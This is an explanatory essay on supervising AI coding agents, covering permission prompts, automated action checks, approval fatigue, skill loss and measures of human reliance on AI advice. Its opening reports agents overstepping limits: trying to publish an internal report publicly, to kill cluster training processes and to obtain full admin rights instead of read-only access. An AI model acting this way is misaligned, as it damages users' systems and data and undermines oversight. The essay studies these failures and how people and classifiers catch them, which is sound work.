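Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three near misses at the company, all stopped by an automated check. In one, the agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes on a large computing cluster, which would have ended training runs on hundreds of chips. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing, but the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control.

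Permission prompts are meant to prevent such accidents, but they often fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval, and in 31 the user approved a command without enough information about its effect (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

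### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval of each action by default, though users could turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users, with records from late 2025 and early 2026:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
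| Turns in which the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

These figures could reflect complacency, with people turning off the prompts because nothing had gone wrong yet. They could also reflect a sensible move from approving every step to watching for trouble. Anthropic favours the second reading because people interrupted more as they gained experience, which suggests they were still paying attention.

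That argument has some merit, but interruptions could also rise among people who are watching less closely. Suppose a new user stops the agent 12 times in 100 turns, 7 by refusing a permission prompt and 5 by interrupting. After turning the prompts off, the user can stop it only by interrupting, and does so 9 times in 100 turns. Interruptions have nearly doubled, although the user now stops the agent less often. Longer turns would have a similar effect, since they give people more time to interrupt.

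Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason for the study. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone.

The experienced users may also differ from the newer ones in ways unrelated to experience. The records cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

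Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this as a good sign too. Both interpretations may be correct, but the amount of intervention is a weak test if more can mean alertness and less can mean a better agent. The success rate is more informative, though Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

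### What approval rates leave out

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Researchers cannot tell from an acceptance rate alone whether users were complacent or used good judgement; they would also need to know which actions were wrong. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts. But people may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

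*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners' permission decisions, points out that someone who keeps approving an agent's requests may be acting from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, without trusting the agent any more than before.

In a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced players competed alongside AI agents that could answer questions on their own. A team could mute an agent it no longer trusted. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could work out when each muting would have gained the most points. From a log of the mutings alone, they could have learned only that the teams were paying attention. Just 9% of mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. This standard was harsh because it assumed perfect knowledge of how the agents would answer,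 and muting still helped eight of the nine teams.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did nothing.) Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a classifier that reviews each action before it runs. The published totals imply this breakdown:

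| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89.0%. If a command had needed approval from both, together they would have stopped 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The testers also got worse over a session, catching about 17% early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

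The testers had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. The catch rate also doesn't show how many harmless commands the check would block. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that this one still let 11% through.

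Anthropic also compared real sessions flagged by its safety systems. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm. Anthropic made the automated check the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

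If approving every step protected people as poorly as this test suggests, experienced users gave up little safety when they turned off the approval prompts. The test does not show whether they catch more problems by watching the agent and interrupting it.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how they review the agents' code and actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

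Knowing about the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Of the developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

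The survey gives some support to the complacency reading. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in agents' freedom, while differences between tasks explained only 2.1%. One would expect the task to matter much more if developers were matching an agent's freedom to its reliability at each kind of work. However, most of the remaining variation is unexplained, and some of it may come from individuals who adjust to the task in their own way.

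All these answers are self-reported, and people may not know how closely they read a prompt. Inspecting the lines an agent has changed may help. Developers who did this were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review, including commands that could destroy data. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the changed lines give people something concrete to check.

### What reviewers notice

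Developers who let the agent work undisturbed can still check the result, but many rely on signs of success that a faulty program can also show. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that guarantee fails. Its 36 participants completed Python tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only general checks, some saw evidence of the fault but misread it, and some never produced evidence that would have exposed it. For example, someone who tests a date-sorting program only on dates from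 a single year will not discover that it ignores the year.

Showing people more of the agent's work does not necessarily help. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's steps. Summaries could hide the errors. A new interface, designed to let people move between a high-level specification and the details, made participants more confident, especially when they were wrong. Many participants repeated the task themselves to check the result, which few people would do in ordinary work because checking would then take as much work as the agent had saved.

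It may be easier to prevent an agent's problematic actions than to notice them afterwards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer. The method had more effect on how many problematic actions users faced than on their ability to correct them.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents as now designed damage the abilities their supervisors need. An agent produces plans, commands and commentary faster than anyone can read them, and users have to follow all this while doing their own work. They start approving by habit. Because they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill and project knowledge they would need to step in. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators.

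They add that the damage could also reach the agents through training. If developers train agents using a user's approval as a sign of success, a tired user who accepts any fluent summary will teach the agent to write fluent summaries. They present this feedback loop as possible but not yet observed.

Their remedies are partly for the companies that build agents and partly for the organisations that use them:

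| Measure | Who would act | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Have users record their own view before they see the agent's | Builder | Keeping an independent judgement |
| Set limits within which the agent needs no approval | Builder | Saving attention for decisions that need it |
| Present related changes together for review | Builder | Letting people judge a whole piece of work |
| Schedule regular work without AI | Employer | Preserving skill |
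| Require breaks and rotate people between tasks | Employer | Preventing fatigue |
| Plant known errors in the agent's output | Employer | Measuring how many reviewers catch |
| Drop output targets that discourage careful review | Employer | Removing a reason to approve by default |

An employer that planted errors would know which actions were wrong, information that usage records lack. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could also use such monitoring to judge staff.

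One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages to read, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their answer to those who expect better tools to solve the problem is that tools are necessary but cannot cure the fatigue of a long shift. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated this, and that training on human approval will not achieve it if the people giving approval have stopped checking.

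The argument has the most support on attention. The testers who saw the most prompts caught the fewest dangerous commands. The survey by Wu and colleagues also supports this, since 63% of developers found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding, even though 83% said agents reduced their workload. The claim about lasting loss of skill has less support, because it rests largely on evidence from other kinds of work and on people's own accounts, and the studies of doctors who worked with AI gave mixed results. The distinction matters in practice because a break may restore attention but will not restore a lost skill.

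Anthropic's usage study also opposes requiring people to approve every action, which it says adds friction without necessarily adding safety. Mitchell and colleagues would probably agree, since they too want to save people's attention for the decisions that matter. Many developers seem to want the same. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a design for agents with adjustable freedom, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. But someone has to decide in advance which actions matter, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation.

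### Learning to program with AI help

A developer can supervise an agent only if they understand the code, and newcomers may now learn their trade with AI from the start. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using AI affects learning in a randomised trial with 52 programmers, most of them experienced. All had two tasks to complete with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

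The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). They were not significantly faster on average. All of them finished both tasks, though, while four people without AI ran out of time. The quiz gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor most needs. People without AI had met more errors during the tasks, typically three instead of one, and had to work out the causes themselves.

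Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
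| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the apparent average of the group without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned only who had the AI, not how they used it, so we can't conclude that asking for explanations prevents the loss. Those who asked good questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and the groups were tiny.

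The trial also lasted about an hour and paid a flat fee, so participants had less reason to learn the library than they would in a job. It tested a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to cause a larger loss because they require even less of the user. That is plausible, but an agent could also give a learner more time for design, which the quiz did not cover.

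Usage records cannot settle the matter, because they show what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while large-scale usage records do not capture it. Some developers already protect their skills. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

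## When a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

Employers often put a person and an AI on the same case, hoping the two will do better together than either would alone. Researchers call this result complementarity, or synergy. A team can fall short of this demanding standard even when the AI helps the person. If a radiologist reads scans more accurately with an AI's help, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still, the radiologist's involvement has lowered accuracy.

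### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers the search returned, 74 qualified, and these reported 106 experiments and 370 separate results.

The researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation, so that results from different tasks can be compared. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pairs scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two working alone.

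| Comparison | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, in tasks where people chose between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, in tasks where people created something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
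| Same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So the AI usually helped people, but not enough for the pair to match the better partner. The +0.64 is probably somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner.

Creation tasks, such as writing text or code, did significantly better than decision tasks, but they accounted for only 34 of the results, and their average gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something combines parts that need insight with routine parts, so each partner can do what it does best. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Only three experiments divided the task between the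 partners beforehand, so this promising idea is almost untested. Their average was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Explanations and confidence scores, which researchers have studied far more, made no significant difference.

The average is a poor guide to how any particular system will perform, because the results varied enormously and sampling error explains very little of the variation. It also gives all mistakes equal weight, but a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent rare, fatal mistakes.

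The comparison also requires an employer to know whether the person or the AI performs better alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. A randomised test of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together would settle the question, but few employers run one.

The AI systems in these experiments are old by late 2026. Newer ones beat people at more tasks, and pairs did worst where the AI was the stronger partner. The trials of doctors using GPT-4 on written cases fit this pattern, since doctors with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone.

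### Fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds

One group of researchers tested several tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. Two of the tasks had opposite results:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at judging when to trust it and when to trust themselves.

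Another possible explanation is that people judging the reviews knew too little to add anything to the AI's answers. They were right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question, which is barely better than guessing. The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks. If its mistakes were unrelated to people's, at least one partner would have been right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The pairs came close to that limit with the birds but fell far short of it with the reviews. Guesses would be right about half the time when the AI was wrong, but nobody could tell which ones were right, so most of the gain from the AI's 73% to 88% was unattainable. If this explanation is correct, teaching people when to trust the AI would mostly have taught them to accept its answer.

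### Telling people who was right

A birdwatcher has spent years finding out which identifications were correct, but participants in AI experiments rarely get a similar chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 studies in the meta-analysis and recorded what participants had a chance to learn. The typical study had one session, about 30 questions and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback, which tells participants the correct answer after a decision.

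Feedback seemed to matter most in studies that also showed explanations:

| Studies with AI explanations | Results | Pair against the better partner (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Outcome feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The gain with feedback is tentative because its interval includes zero. The two rows differ by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

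There is a plausible reason for this pattern. Suppose an AI that reads chest X-rays sometimes highlights the edge of the image, and is usually wrong when it does. A doctor who learns each patient's true diagnosis could notice this after a few dozen cases and start to distrust those readings. Without the diagnoses, the doctor can't use the highlighting to judge when the AI is wrong, and the highlighting may just make the AI look thorough.

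But these results are correlational, as Berger and colleagues say. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Only four of the ten studies with feedback also showed explanations. In one of those four, by Bansal and colleagues, people and the AI were about equally good, which gives a pair a better chance of beating both partners regardless of feedback. Explanations added no benefit in that experiment. A positive average for "explanations with feedback" therefore doesn't show that the explanations helped. Berger and colleagues got results in the same direction when they adjusted for other features of the studies, but such adjustments can't correct for much with so few studies.

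The re-analysis could also understate how much people learn, because most studies reported only an average over the whole session, including the early questions. Berger and colleagues found three data sets that recorded each answer. In these, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only if they had informative cues about when to do so. A direct test would randomly assign both explanations and feedback, then score the later questions separately.

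Feedback is also harder to arrange at work than in a laboratory. Berger and colleagues note that people learn less when feedback is late or noisy, and feedback about a cancer missed at screening comes late.

### Evidence counted twice

Even an accurate AI may add little if it relies on evidence the person already has. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It treats evidence as a set of clues, some known to the person, some to the AI and some to both. Four quantities determine how often the person makes the right choice after seeing the AI's advice:

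- Capability is how much evidence the person or the AI has.
- Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.
- Awareness is how far the person allows for the overlap.
- Trust is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, with 1 as full weight. (This is closer to reliance than to trust as an attitude.)

For someone who ignores the overlap and treats the AI's advice as entirely new evidence, the formula is:

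accuracy = Φ( (h + t × a) / √(2 × (h + t² × a + 2 × t × a × o)) )

Here h is the person's capability, a is the AI's capability, t is the trust and o is the overlap. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. The person alone is right with probability Φ(√(h/2)), and the AI alone is right with probability Φ(√(a/2)).

Suppose the person has ten clues and the AI has five, each worth 0.1, so their capabilities are 1 and 0.5. Alone, the person is right 76.0% of the time and the AI 69.1%. If the AI's five clues are all new to the person, who gives them full weight, the person uses 15 clues and is right Φ(1.5/√3), or 80.7%, of the time. If the person already has all five and still gives the AI's full weight, the person counts those clues twice, and accuracy is Φ(1.5/√5), or 74.9%, slightly worse than working alone.

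The table also shows someone who ignores the overlap but gives the AI only half weight, and someone who allows for the overlap perfectly:

| AI's evidence the person already has | Ignores overlap, full weight | Ignores overlap, half weight | Allows for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| Half | 77.3% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| All | 74.9% | 75.6% | 76.0% |

Trusting the AI less can therefore protect a person who doesn't notice the overlap. It wastes some of the AI's new evidence but reduces the harm from counting old evidence twice. At full weight, this AI makes the person's judgments worse once the overlap exceeds 75%, a threshold that rises to 87.5% at half weight.

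With a stronger AI, low trust hurts the pair. If half of the AI's evidence is shared with the person, the AI alone beats the pair once its accuracy passes about 82% when the person gives its advice full weight, but about 80% when they give it half weight. Knowing the AI's accuracy is not enough to decide how much weight its advice deserves, because that also depends on how much of its evidence is new to the person. Someone could know that this AI is right 69.1% of the time and still give it too much weight.

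Making an AI more capable will not necessarily increase the share of its evidence that is new to the person. In the model, if an AI picks up more clues at random from the same pool, the expected share stays the same. Kong and colleagues therefore suggest training AI systems to supply what people miss, which could improve the pair's decisions even if the AI became no more accurate.

### What online workers did with good advice

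Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a data set in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Their analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 of these workers, who had answered alone before seeing a definite recommendation from one of two language models. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with help, but whether the pair beat the AI depended on the model:

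| | AI alone | Worker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

The workers with GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. The small difference for Llama, a weaker model, could easily be due to chance.

Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the worker chose the model's answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right chose the model's answer 92% of the time and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. The workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, whereas the rule used only the worker's confidence and how often the model had got that question right over repeated attempts, a figure that a real workplace would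 seldom have.

These data are good evidence that workers relied too little on a strong AI, but they are not a test of whether low trust protects people. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At the low weight these workers gave the AI, the model predicts harm only when overlap exceeds about 86%. Overlap may be higher where people and software learn from the same material, and it reached about 20% in mathematics. Kong and colleagues propose applying the method to radiologists, but warn that estimates from online workers may not carry over to medicine.

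### Information only the person has

Low overlap between what a person and an AI know is a good reason to consult the person, but it can make it harder to decide when to do so. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this problem mathematically in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. Their example is a doctor who has cared for a patient for years and knows things that no medical AI can find in the records.

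Suppose a hospital uses software to send each case either to an AI or to a doctor. Among patients with a certain kind of record, the AI diagnoses 80% correctly. The doctor knows half of these patients well and has just met the other half, and diagnoses 95% of the first group correctly and 70% of the second. If the software can't tell the groups apart, it does best by sending everyone to the doctor, who will diagnose 82.5% correctly. If it could send only the familiar patients to the doctor and the rest to the AI, 87.5% would get the right diagnosis.

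The hospital could record which patients a doctor knows, but not everything a doctor notices in the room. Any deferral rule must identify the cases where each partner is better. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when that expertise depends on information the system can't observe. Software that combines the two partners' answers typically receives only the doctor's verdict, so it can't distinguish a confident diagnosis from a guess.

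This is a reason to let the doctor decide when to consult the AI, since the doctor at least knows which patients are familiar. But that arrangement works only if the doctor can also judge when the AI is likely to be better, which people in the hotel-review experiment apparently could not do.

### How to score reliance

To learn why pairs fall short, researchers must measure how people use advice, but they disagree about how to measure it and even about what to call it. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), when a person first gives a wrong answer and then switches to the AI's right one, this is appropriate reliance in one scheme, correct AI reliance in another, and "beneficial over-reliance" in a third.

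Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed that two ways of judging how much a person relies on an AI can contradict each other. When a pair beats the person alone but not the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too little. Yet when researchers count accepted and rejected advice, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting the AI's mistakes, which looks like following it too much.

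Their solution is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and picks the one more likely to be right. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 68, of which they get 60 right. The 32 disagreements are of two kinds that an expert could tell apart:

| Kind of question | Disagreements | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 20 | 17 | 3 |
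| Unusual | 12 | 3 | 9 |

Always following the AI would give 80 right answers, compared with 72 for always keeping the person's own answer. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on routine questions and the person on unusual ones, and gets 60 + 17 + 9, or 86, right. The pair can therefore get at most 6 more right answers than the AI alone.

Now suppose the person follows the AI in 16 of the 32 disagreements, rightly in 12 and wrongly in 4. They finish with 80 right answers, the same as the AI alone. Their over-reliance rate by the usual count is 60%, because they ended up agreeing with 12 of the AI's 20 mistakes, although they had made 8 of those mistakes themselves. But by Guo and colleagues' measure they relied on the AI too little, because the ideal decision-maker follows it in 20 disagreements.

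The measure also separates two reasons for the missing 6 points. Someone who followed the AI only 16 times, but always on routine questions, would average 83.2 right answers. The 2.8 points between 86 and 83.2 are the "reliance loss", which comes from following the AI too rarely overall. The other 3.2 points are the "discrimination loss", which comes from following it on the wrong questions.

Guo and colleagues applied this measure to three earlier experiments. In one on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from people's answers, so the experiment could hardly have found complementarity. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school questions, the pairs beat both partners but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. People followed the AI slightly too often, but this explained little of the shortfall.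 Nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. If that is right, telling people how accurate the AI was overall would not have helped them much, and they needed some sign of which of its answers were doubtful.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who had to record their own prediction first came closer to the right overall level of reliance on the AI, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

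The ideal score is difficult to estimate. In Guo and colleagues' main figures, the ideal decision-maker learns from the same answers used to score it, which exaggerates how much better people could have done. They report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. The method also requires a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit a doctor who sees the AI's estimate of a dose and settles on one between that and their own.

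### Whether participants could have done better

Participants in an experiment may also lack the information they need to make the best choice. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers should not call people's decisions biased unless an ideal decision-maker could have found the best choice from the information participants received. (Hullman and Hartline also worked on Guo's measure.) Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

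They give the example of people deciding whether to book a flight that an AI predicts will be on time or delayed. In one version the payoffs are:

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

With these payoffs, booking is the better choice only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. Suppose the AI predicts that a flight will be on time, but the true chance of a delay is 40%. Booking loses 10 cents on average and not booking gains 2 cents, so a sensible person turns the flight down even though the AI is probably right. If the plane leaves on time, a researcher who checks only whether people followed correct advice will record this decision as under-reliance.

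A participant who doesn't know the payoffs, or has no way to estimate the chance of a delay, can't work this out. Participants will guess differently, and the researcher may mistake their guesses for bias. Only 7 of the 39 studies rewarded participants using the same scoring that they used to judge them.

This criticism does not overturn the meta-analysis's average. Hullman and colleagues accept that an experiment can show which group was more accurate even if its participants lacked information, but they dispute the explanation for the result. Pairs may have been less accurate than the AI because nobody told people how often it was wrong or how serious each mistake would be. An employer can supply that information more easily than correct a bias. Berger and colleagues argue on the same grounds that the literature is too pessimistic.

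### Decisions without a settled question

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to trust calibration as a general goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI recommends the left path, correctly explaining that it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head.

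By the usual measures the hiker relied on the AI appropriately, because its advice was correct. But the shorter path was perhaps the wrong thing to ask about. The hiker might have done better to look for shelter, wait for the fog to clear or turn back, and neither the hiker nor the AI raised those options.

Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small-world and large-world problems. In a small world, the options, possible outcomes and goal are all known, as when someone labels a picture of a bird. In a large world, some of these are unknown or unsettled. Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration suits only small worlds, because it requires a correct answer to judge the AI against and a fixed goal. An AI can also change what its user wants, and so change the standard by which people judge it.

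This puts Benk and Sokol at odds with attempts to make the measures more rigorous. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker needs a score for every outcome, but Benk and Sokol say these scores are available only after the hard part of the decision is over. They agree with Hullman and colleagues that many experiments define the decision poorly. Hullman and colleagues would treat such studies as describing what people do, not as evidence that they chose badly. Benk and Sokol reply that this rules out judging the decisions people most need help with.

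Guo's method could handle the hiker's case if the score counted injuries as well as minutes. The dispute is about who decides what goes into the score, and when. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people work out their goals and options before recommending anything. Miller's proposal for software that offers evidence instead of a recommendation would partly do this. Benk and Sokol offer no experiment and no replacement for the measures they criticise, and they concede that most people would find it absurd to call a decision successful if it put the hiker in hospital.

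Their objection seems right about whole decisions but weaker about the parts, because large decisions usually contain small questions with definite answers. No experiment can score the aims and values involved in deciding whether to strike a target, but people could have checked whether the building in Minab was still part of a naval base. Similarly, a doctor and a patient may have no correct answer to find when they weigh a longer life against a harsher treatment, but there is a correct answer about whether the scan shows a tumour. Trust calibration still matters for these smaller questions, though a person could get all of them right and still choose badly.
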